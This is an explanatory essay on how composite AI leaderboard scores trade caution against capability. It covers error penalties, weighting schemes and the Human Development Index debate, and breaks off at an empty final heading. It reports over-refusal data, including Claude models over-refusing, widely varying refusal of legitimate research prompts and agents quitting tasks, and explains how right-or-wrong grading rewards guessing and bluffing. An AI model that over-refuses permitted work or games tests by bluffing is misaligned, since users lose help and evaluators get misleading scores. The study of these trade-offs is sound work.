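# How composite AI scores trade caution against capability

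## What composite scores measure and what counts as caution

A composite score combines several separate measurements into a single number, usually a weighted average. Many leaderboards rank artificial intelligence (AI) models by such a score, and developers, customers and journalists tend to read the ranking as a measure of quality. A model's rank depends both on how much it can do and on how the score's designers chose to treat a model that says "I don't know" or turns down a request.

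The way a score treats wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. If the score counts only right answers, o4-mini leads by two points. If each wrong answer also subtracts a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads easily, with −4 points per hundred questions against −51. However, a model that declined every question would score 0 under this second rule and beat both.

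### Benchmarks, leaderboards and their readers

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), following earlier work by Raji and colleagues, defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric. The dataset holds the test items and the labels that mark which responses count as right, and the metric turns a model's responses into a score. A leaderboard is a public ranking that its operator updates as new models arrive. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) distinguishes leaderboards that use fixed test sets from "arenas", which rank models by people's votes on their answers.

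Composite scores merge the results of several benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, for example, merges nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the results page for its own test of factual knowledge. The technique is much older than AI leaderboards. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), reviewing practice at the European Commission, used "index" and "composite indicator" for any mathematical combination of a set of indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* offers guidelines for composite indicators that rank countries on matters such as industrial competitiveness.

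Developers may run benchmarks regularly while building a model because the tests are a fairly cheap and quick signal of progress, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) points out. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats published scores as stand-ins for abilities that customers cannot assess directly, and adds that investors move capital toward high scorers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) attributes "enormous sway" over media, industry and academia to one ranking, Chatbot Arena.

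Other evidence, however, suggests that rankings have limited influence on which models people choose. When Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers, seven said they chose models mainly on the advice of peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. The researchers generally distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. The sample was small and recruited through one university department and personal contacts, so it can't establish how much rankings influence people in general. A company choosing a model for a product may well behave differently.

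### Four cautious behaviours

A language model may decline a request because it has no reliable answer, which is called abstention, or because a safety policy rules the answer out, which is called refusal. A model may refuse a request that it could carry out well.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an experiment on Llama 3.1. The researchers measured how the model's internal activations shift between answerable and unanswerable questions, and extracted the part of that shift common to three datasets. They then added it to the model's activations while asking who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but the model falsely replied that there was no record of any such person. When the researchers instead added the shift between harmless and harmful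 prompts, the model refused to discuss the question, replying, "I can't provide information on that."

The two behaviours are nonetheless connected. When Lim and colleagues subtracted the abstention shift, their three models answered between 72% and 100% of a set of harmful prompts, including requests they would otherwise have declined. Those figures include harmless answers, and the models were fairly small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Editing activations is also less precise than ordinary training. Still, the result gives some reason to worry that a developer who suppresses "I don't know" answers could unintentionally weaken safety refusals.

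Asking for clarification is different again, because the model postpones the task and may still finish it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that acts through software tools), asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. When it stopped, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clear up a vague request in 13% and to get approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary, so asking more often doesn't prove better judgment.

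Asking too few questions can also be a fault. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were ambiguous, contradictory, nonsensical or missing necessary detail. The models produced substantive content anyway in 58.0% to 98.8% of cases. Gupta counted refusals that ended the exchange separately from those that asked for more information, whereas a plain refusal rate would combine the two.

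An agent can also stop a task partway through. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios involving tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The user's requests were innocent but left out something important. When explicitly told to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information, agents gained an average of 0.40 points for safety on a scale from 0 to 3 and lost 0.03 for helpfulness. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score more than doubled while its helpfulness hardly changed. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell more, from 1.164 to 0.852. The average loss may be small partly because the scenarios were built to contain a hazard. On everyday errands, where most tasks are safe to finish, the same instructions could reduce helpfulness a good deal more.

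### Why one count of declined requests misleads

Not all papers separate these behaviours. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", which covers unanswerable questions, low confidence and conflicts with human values. This broad definition suits a survey of methods for getting models to decline, but it is less well suited to scoring. Ravikumar (2026) argues in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that safety refusals belong in safety benchmarks, because including them in a capability score would confound safety with capability.

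Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how much counting refusals as failures can change a model's ranking. Safety classifiers screened each prompt and blocked the ones they flagged, many of them about biology or cybersecurity, before they reached the model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the testing firm therefore let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handle whatever Fable 5 refused. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the stricter count took Fable 5 from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th place, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The lower figure is a poor measure of how much science the model knows, and the higher one partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. The firm's overall index fell only from 75.14%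 to 74.92%, so a reader who saw only the composite would have missed the large drop on GPQA Diamond.

The problem recurred with the next version. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench, a test of site reliability engineering, needed help from a fallback model. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

Sorting replies into finer categories can show differences in refusal rates that the share of prompts answered doesn't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the developers of Beam, an open-weight model, sorts replies to 100,000 user prompts into refusals, pivots, clarifying questions and answers. Beam answered 94.7% of the prompts and GPT-OSS-120B, another open-weight model, answered 93.6%, but GPT-OSS-120B refused outright 4.3% of the time and Beam 2.3%.

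Declining can also do harm. A person with a legitimate question goes without help, and in automated work one refusal can disrupt other steps. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that a refusal at any step in a protein-design chain ends the whole run. They gave 19 models sets of three nearly identical research prompts that differed only in the biological risk of the target protein. Across the models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

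Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 separated the two best but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was markedly worse at separating them than its predecessors, and no better at spotting the riskier requests. The authors consider even the riskier prompts legitimate research, though, so it is unclear how many of them a model should refuse.

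A model that gets better at refusing harmful requests can also refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refused more. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A single refusal rate that combines harmful and harmless requests could rise for either model because it refused more harmful requests or because it refused more harmless ones.

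### Accuracy, coverage and two error rates

Scoring is simpler for factual questions. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (A) | right answers ÷ all questions | 50/100 = 50% |
| Coverage | attempted questions ÷ all questions | 70/100 = 70% |
| Error rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 20/100 = 20% |
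| Hallucination rate (H) | wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 20/50 = 40% |

The hallucination rate follows Artificial Analysis's definition, which also puts partial answers in the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of holding back when it fails to produce the right one. The error rate measures how often a user will get a wrong answer. Given any two of accuracy (A), error rate and hallucination rate (H), a reader can usually work out the third, because the error rate equals H × (1 − A), here 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Coverage is accuracy plus the error rate.

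The two kinds of error rate can differ widely. A model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and never abstains, has an error rate of 5% but a hallucination rate of 100%. Publishers also use these terms differently. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. Under the definition in the table, the same results give about 33% and 99%.

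A low hallucination rate also doesn't require much knowledge. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, at 8%.

### Where caution enters a ranking

A publisher can handle caution in a ranking in three ways, one of which is to leave it out. A leaderboard that sorts models by accuracy gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, and OpenAI says such scoreboards dominate.

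A publisher can instead count caution inside the composite, for instance by including a test that deducts points for wrong answers or one that measures refusals. Good results on other tests can then make up for a poor result on caution, and vice versa. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The firm included the harmless requests because otherwise "a model that refused everything would receive the highest score".

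The remaining option is to report caution beside the main ranking. Artificial Analysis does this too. It gives the Safety Index its own leaderboard and plots it against the Intelligence Index, leaving readers to decide how much of one they would give up for the other.

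## How weights and averaging set the price of caution

When a publisher includes caution in a composite score, the formula determines how many points of capability make up for one lost point of safety. A reader who knows the formula can work out this number even if it isn't on the leaderboard.

### Building the score

Designers choose a composite score's measurements, rescale them to a common unit, give each one a weight and average the results. All four steps affect how large a gain in capability offsets a given loss of caution.

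In their joint handbook, the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre call weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. Even equal weights reflect a judgement that every measurement is worth the same. The two organisations test several methods on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents and schooling. Patents get 17% of the weight from factor analysis, a statistical method that groups correlated indicators, but 9% when experts compare the indicators in pairs. Finland comes first under every method, but South Korea is fifth with equal weights and second with the weights from the paired comparisons.

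The choice of measurements also sets weights, sometimes unintentionally. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, takes a plain average of nine metrics. A language model scores six of them, so its judgements make up 67% of the total weight. Similarly, a publisher that took a plain average of nine capability tests and one safety test would give safety a tenth of the weight.

Overlapping tests have a similar effect. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that two of the six tests on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models, so the average counted nearly the same thing twice. But correlation alone doesn't show that a test is redundant. The OECD gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 but may still measure different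 things.

### The exchange rate in an arithmetic mean

Suppose a composite combines capability (C) and safety (S), each out of 100, with weights w_C and w_S that add up to 1:

score = w_C × C + w_S × S

A one-point drop in safety lowers a model's composite score by w_S points, and a one-point gain in capability raises it by w_C. The model therefore needs to gain w_S/w_C points of capability to offset each point of safety it loses. If capability has 75% of the weight and safety 25%, that is a third of a point. The rate is the same at every level, so a fall in safety from 95 to 94 lowers the composite as much as a fall from 15 to 14.

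Take two models. Model A scores 70 for capability and 80 for safety, and model B scores 60 and 95. A is ahead by 10 points on capability and B by 15 on safety, so B wins only if

15 × w_S > 10 × (1 − w_S)

which means that safety must have more than 40% of the weight. At exactly 40%, both models score 74. At 25%, A wins by 72.5 to 68.75, and at 50%, B wins by 77.5 to 75. Neither result is a mistake. They answer different questions about how much capability a point of safety is worth. If A had been ahead on both measures, no choice of weights could have put B first.

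People usually choose weights to reflect importance, as the OECD notes, but in an average the weights work as trade-offs. If a designer who thinks safety matters most gives it 60% of the weight and capability the other 40%, a gain of 1.5 points in capability fully offsets each point lost in safety, even for a model that is already dangerous.

### The exchange rate in a geometric mean

A geometric mean multiplies the measurements instead of adding them:

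score = C^w_C × S^w_S

Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum of log C and log S, so what matters is the proportional change in each measurement. For small changes, the exchange rate is

(w_S/w_C) × (C/S)

With equal weights, if a model has the same score for capability and safety, a one-point gain in capability offsets a one-point loss in safety. If its capability score is twice its safety score, it takes two points of capability to offset each lost point of safety.

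da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, give a formula that covers both kinds of mean and several others. In the notation used here, the exchange rate is (w_S/w_C) × (C/S)^(1−p), where p is a number that the designer chooses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and 0 gives the geometric mean. The lower the value of p, the harder it is for a strength to make up for a weakness.

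The table applies the formula with equal weights to two models. Model C scores 95 for capability and 40 for safety, and model D scores 65 for both.

| Type of average | p | Model C | Model D | Capability points that offset one lost safety point in model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 67.5 | 65 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 61.6 | 65 | 2.4 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 56.3 | 65 | 5.6 |
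| Minimum | −∞ | 40 | 65 | No amount is enough |

C wins under the arithmetic mean, and D wins under all the others. The minimum is close to a gate, a rule that removes all credit when a model breaks a stated condition.

The type of average also affects which improvements raise a developer's score most. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If the first country raises one of its low scores by a point, its geometric mean rises by 0.40, while a one-point gain raises the second country's by 0.23. The developer of a capable but unsafe model would likewise gain more from improving safety under a geometric mean than under an arithmetic one.

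A geometric mean penalises an uneven profile in either direction, so it doesn't favour caution as such. A model with 40 for capability and 95 for safety also scores 61.6, and it needs only 0.42 points of capability to offset a lost point of safety. A model that refused every request might score 100 for safety and 0 for capability. Its arithmetic mean would be 50, ahead of a model with 45 on both, but its geometric mean would be 0.

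The choice of method makes little difference when a profile's scores are balanced. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on invented data for ten countries and found that most gave similar rankings. Rankings differed mainly for countries with unbalanced scores and under methods that derived the weights from the data.

### Why a large weight can have little influence

A measurement can have half the weight in a composite and still hardly affect the ranking. Suppose the safety scores on a leaderboard all lie between 92 and 98, while capability scores range from 30 to 80. With equal weights, two models' composite scores can differ by at most 3 points because of safety, but by up to 25 because of capability. The least safe model can therefore tie with the safest by scoring 6 points higher on capability.

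Rescaling changes this. The common min-max method subtracts the lowest score from each model's score and divides by the range, so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. In the original units, the exchange rate for an arithmetic mean then becomes

(w_S/w_C) × (range of capability/range of safety)

which here is 50/6. One lost point of safety now takes 8.3 points of capability to offset, although the weights are still equal.

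Rescaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose model E scores 80 for capability and 92 for safety, and model F scores 50 and 98. Without rescaling, E wins by 86 to 74. With it, F wins by 70 to 50. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the six-point safety gap means. If the safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model turns down, E complies with 8% of them and F with 2%, a fourfold difference that changes the raw average by only three points. If the gap is mostly measurement noise, rescaling magnifies it.

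Min-max scores also depend on which other models are on the list. If a new model joins with 50 for capability and 62 for safety, the range of safety scores grows from 6 points to 36. E's rescaled safety score rises from 0 to 83, and E overtakes F by 91.7 to 70, although neither model has changed. Standardised scores (z-scores), which measure how many standard deviations a model is from the average, have the same weakness. Fixed upper and lower bounds avoid it and, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out, make scores comparable over time, but whoever picks the bounds also sets the exchange rate between capability and safety.

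Another approach, the mean win rate, uses only the order of the models on each test and ignores the size of the gaps between them. A model's score is the share of other models it outscores, averaged over the tests. Safety scores bunched between 92 and 98 then count as much as widely spread capability scores, but a lead of a tenth of a point can count as much as a lead of thirty points.

Ranking models by mean win rate may also make a leaderboard harder to game. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. For BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median across 4,507 models was 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate. Under the arithmetic mean, very large gains on some tasks can make up for mediocre results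 on the rest, while a win rate limits how much any one task can contribute.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known dispute over exchange rates between the components of a composite score concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The index combines life expectancy, education and income. UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three rescaled components until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean (Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*).

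Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, gave UNDP's reasons for switching to the geometric mean. Under the old formula, a country could make up for poor health with higher income at the same rate however bad its health became. They considered this unrealistic, since access to education matters little to someone who is starving. The geometric mean also has the technical advantage that multiplying all the scores on one component by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas in an arithmetic mean it changes that component's effective weight.

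Subtracting a lower bound does affect a geometric mean, and UNDP's rescaling did that. Life expectancy ran from 20 years to 83.2, and income, on a logarithmic scale, from $163 per person to $108,211. Write y for a country's average income and L for its life expectancy. With these bounds, an arithmetic mean would price a year of life at about 0.103 × y, or roughly a tenth of average income, in every country. The geometric mean prices it at

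y × ln(y/163) ÷ (L − 20)

As income falls toward $163, the logarithm falls toward zero and takes the price of a year of life with it.

Martin Ravallion, then head of research on development at the World Bank, objected to the results. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated that an extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries under the new index. An arithmetic mean with the same bounds would have given about $18 for Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents a person but shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score. The highest valuation was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while average incomes differed by a factor of 460. Ravallion attributed the fall in the valuations mainly to the geometric mean, not to the new bounds. In *Troubling tradeoffs in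 the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) added that the index now valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

UNDP had already answered an earlier version of the criticism. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead different kinds of worthwhile life, not welfare. An extra dollar expands those opportunities greatly in a very poor country and hardly at all in a rich one, so the ratio between the two effects will naturally look very large. On this view, it was wrong to read the figures as the value of longevity. Rodríguez added that the new formula made little practical difference. Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

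Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that UNDP could not defend the new formula for how it handled substitution while dismissing the trade-offs as irrelevant, because substitution "is all about its tradeoffs". An alternative index by the economist Satya Chakravarty would also have made it harder to substitute one component for another, without such odd valuations. Rodríguez objected to that index because Ravallion had offered no ethical reason for dropping the HDI's special treatment of income.

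Ravallion makes the stronger case on whether the exchange rates matter. An index that ranks countries has these rates whatever its designers call them, and UNDP could have checked them before it adopted the formula. It is less clear that his alternative was better overall. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. UNDP kept the geometric mean, which still appears in its *Technical Notes* (2025).

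An AI leaderboard could run into the same problem. If its designers applied min-max rescaling and then took a geometric mean with equal weights, the exchange rate would be

(C − lowest C) ÷ (S − lowest S)

On the earlier leaderboard, where capability starts at 30 and safety at 92, a model with 70 for capability and 95 for safety would need to gain about 13 points of capability to make up for each point of safety it lost. A model with 31 and 95 would need a third of a point. These rates hold for small changes. Designers who chose the geometric mean to protect safety would therefore have let the least capable models make up for lost safety with very little added capability.

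### Dynascore and adjustable weights

Some designers have let readers decide how much each measure counts. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a leaderboard built at Facebook AI, ranked language models by a composite called the Dynascore. The score combined task performance (usually accuracy or a similar measure), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Fairness and robustness measured how often a model's answer stayed the same after a small change to the input, such as a different name or a typing error.

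Ma and colleagues converted all of these into points of performance. They sorted the models by performance, compared each one with the next, and divided the difference in each other measure, such as speed, by the difference in performance. The average of these ratios served as the exchange rate. If the average was half a gigabyte of saved memory per point of accuracy, saving a whole gigabyte counted as two points. The Dynascore was a weighted average of the converted figures. By default, performance had half the weight and the other measures shared the rest, but users could change the weights and see how the ranking changed.

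On a sentiment test, the default weights ranked DeBERTa first, RoBERTa second and T5 third. When Ma and colleagues shifted weight to speed and memory, FastText, a small and much less accurate model, replaced T5 in third place.

They chose this conversion partly because z-scores had produced strange results. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, T5 scored 67.16 for performance, while a baseline that always gave the most common answer scored 32.41. Yet the baseline had the higher average z-score, 0.10 against −0.07, because T5 used so much memory. The Dynascore put T5 ahead, 37.53 to 22.78.

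Even so, the baseline scored a perfect 100 for fairness and robustness on every task, because a system that ignores its input never changes its answer. Those scores put it above FastText on the sentiment test, although FastText was far more accurate (53.32 against 35.93). A model that refuses everything could raise its composite score through a safety measure in the same way. Ma and colleagues gave performance half the weight because equal weights would have favoured useless but efficient models, but the sentiment ranking shows that this only partly worked.

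The default exchange rates also had a weak basis, because they reflected the differences between existing models rather than what users would be willing to give up. A few near-ties in performance could dominate the average. On the published figures for the sentence test, DeBERTa and RoBERTa differ by 3.9 units of speed per point of performance, while ALBERT and T5, which are almost tied on performance, differ by 19. The rates also shifted whenever someone added a model. Ma and colleagues described them as a starting point for users to adjust.

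Facebook later handed Dynabench, the platform that hosted the leaderboard, to MLCommons, the organisation behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks. MLCommons set up a working group to develop the platform, and a notice on Facebook Research's *dynabench* code repository directs contributors to MLCommons.

### How much weights change AI rankings

Several benchmark designers have recently tested their own weights, and many found that the ranking barely changed. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, grades each task against criteria worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. Its designers tried other scales, including 1, 9, 25 and 100, and tripled the weight of one category at a time. No model moved more than one place. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, never fell below 0.944, so at most about 3% of model pairs changed order. FinTrace's ranking was similarly stable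 when its designers cut the six metrics judged by a language model from two-thirds of the total weight to half.

*StoreBench* (2026) comes closer to a trade-off between capability and caution. It tests agents that run an online shop, and gives business results 70% of the weight, reliability 20% and continuity 10%. When *StoreBench* raised reliability to 40% and cut business results to 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash, by 0.619 to 0.608. The top four agents stayed in the same order, both under these weights and when only business results counted, so they did not reach their positions by sacrificing reliability.

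When models score close together, the weights can decide which one ranks first. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how much models change their register when a prompt calls for it. The same four models led under every composite tested, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked first under the published formula, while Gemma-3-27B ranked first on the formula's main component alone.

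More drastic changes to the weights can rearrange a whole ranking. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests how well language models can stand in for people answering surveys. Putting all the weight on two of the components, correlation and reliability, produced a ranking of models that had a rank correlation of only 0.50 with the original. But a conventional statistical model fitted to the same respondents' data still beat all the language models under every weighting tested.

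In the broadest test, Sha and Zhao applied random sets of weights to the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and a different model came first 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH, one of the six tests. That is still in the top tenth, but hundreds of models would have been better choices for mathematics.

The stable results may not carry over to composites that combine capability with caution. Most of these benchmarks combine different aspects of doing a job well, and a strong model tends to do well on all of them, so the weights make little difference. Sha and Zhao also studied a selected group of 188 models in which scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of −0.64. They proved that in such a group no composite with positive weights can have a correlation above 0.42 with both tests. Across all 4,576 models the correlation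 was positive, at about 0.5, because larger models did better on both. Safety and capability could likewise rise together across a long list of models but trade off among the few that a buyer is seriously considering.

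## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, and how error penalties change it

If the tests in a composite score favour a model that guesses, the composite will too, whatever the weights. Most of the well-known tests use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

### Why a guess never loses points

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If it answers, its expected score is

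p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, so a model never loses points on a question by guessing instead of abstaining. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

OpenAI gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over 10,000 such questions a model that guessed would score about 27 points, while one that admitted it didn't know would score zero. Guessing raises scores much more on multiple-choice tests. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and every question has four options. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second knows no more but guesses at random, so on average it scores 70 and gives 30 wrong answers.

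The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers models that can search the web. Searching raises p on many questions, but when it finds nothing useful, a guess still can't score lower than "I don't know". If the grader accepts only a complete right answer, other cautious responses, such as leaving out a detail the model doubts or asking what the user meant, also score zero.

### How common binary grading is

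OpenAI's article examined how ten influential tests treated "I don't know" in mid-2025. It covered the five tests on the main capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a large evaluation project, and the six on the Open LLM Leaderboard, three of which were also on HELM's. It also included SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which have widely followed leaderboards of their own.

| Test | How it grades a response | Credit for "I don't know" |
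|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | None |
| MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level) | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Omni-MATH | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Checks whether the response follows instructions | None |
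| SWE-bench | Runs tests on a software fix | None |
| WildBench | A language model gives 1 to 10 points | Partial |

Even WildBench, the exception, may favour guessing. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 to 4 points, while a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 to 6. A model that admits it doesn't know could therefore score below one that makes something up.

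Ten tests is a small sample, and the researchers chose them from headline leaderboards. HELM also contains less prominent tests that accept "I don't know", including one on social bias where it is often the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but its main metric is accuracy. On the other hand, several of the ten use language models as graders, which sometimes mark a long wrong answer as right, so bluffing raises scores slightly more than the proof implies.

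OpenAI concludes that the main tests have to change, and that adding a few tests that penalise errors isn't enough. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a composite gives equal weight to ten tests of 100 questions each, nine with binary grading and one that deducts a point for each wrong answer. On every test, a model is unsure about 30 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each one correctly. On average, guessing raises its score by 7.5 points on each binary test and lowers it by 15 points on the tenth, so the composite rises by 5.25 points. The tenth test would have to deduct more than 3.3 points per error before guessing on every test lowered the composite. Even then, a model that could recognise the tenth test could abstain there and guess on the rest.

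### What an error penalty does

The usual remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − λ × (1 − p) = (1 + λ) × p − λ

which is above zero only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below. A designer can set a given threshold by choosing the penalty λ = t/(1 − t).

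| Error penalty (λ) | Confidence threshold (t) | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

Binary grading is the case where the error penalty λ is 0. Raising the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90% takes a ninefold increase in the penalty.

A designer who wants to avoid negative scores can give partial credit for abstentions instead. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, then answering has an expected score of p and beats abstaining under the same condition, p > t. The two rules also rank models identically, because one is a rescaling of the other. Adding λ to each question's score under the penalty rule and dividing by 1 + λ keeps a right answer at 1, raises a wrong answer to 0 and raises an abstention to λ/(1 + λ), which equals t. With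 λ = 1, for example, an abstention scores half a point.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on pattern recognition. Chow considered a classifier that incurs one loss for a wrong label and another for declining to give one, and showed that it should decline whenever its expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from declining. If the loss is 1 for an error and ε for declining, the classifier should answer when its probability of error, 1 − p, is less than ε. Under the penalty rule, abstaining gives up the 1 point that a right answer would have earned, while an error gives up 1 + λ. Dividing the first by the second gives ε = 1/(1 + λ), so the classifier should answer when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is the same threshold as under the penalty rule.

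### SimpleQA under different penalties

OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini shows how small a penalty can change a ranking. If each wrong answer costs λ points, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads over a hundred questions when

22 − 26λ > 24 − 75λ

or λ > 2/49, which is about 0.04. The threshold at that penalty is about 4%. Someone would have to be willing to accept answers with a 1 in 25 chance of being right in order to prefer o4-mini. The published percentages are whole numbers, so the true crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06, but that hardly matters when penalties of 1 or more are common.

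The figures match those in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which also covers five other models. All seven models worked without web access. The last two columns below show the published results with error penalties of 1 and 3 applied.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 15 | −65 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 8 | −84 |
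| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 | −1 | −95 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 | −8 | −112 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 | −20 | −82 |

With an error penalty of λ = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini moves ahead of GPT-4o, which got twice as many questions right. At λ = 3, gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks first, and even gpt-5-thinking-nano, with 11% accuracy, beats o3, with 54%. Knowing less can also make it easier for a model to judge when not to answer. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in it, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

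A model that never answered would score 0, ahead of five of these models at λ = 1 and all of them at λ = 3. More generally, a model beats silence only if

right answers ÷ attempted questions > t

At λ = 1, this means that more than half of the model's answers must be right. The share of correct answers is 22 out of 48, or 46%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24 out of 99, or 24%, for o4-mini. A negative score means that, at that penalty, the model's answers were worse overall than no answers. That doesn't make a silent model a better product, since nobody would use one. These models also weren't told that errors would be penalized. A model that could adjust its threshold to a penalty of 3 might have abstained much more often and scored well above −65.

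### Choosing the penalty

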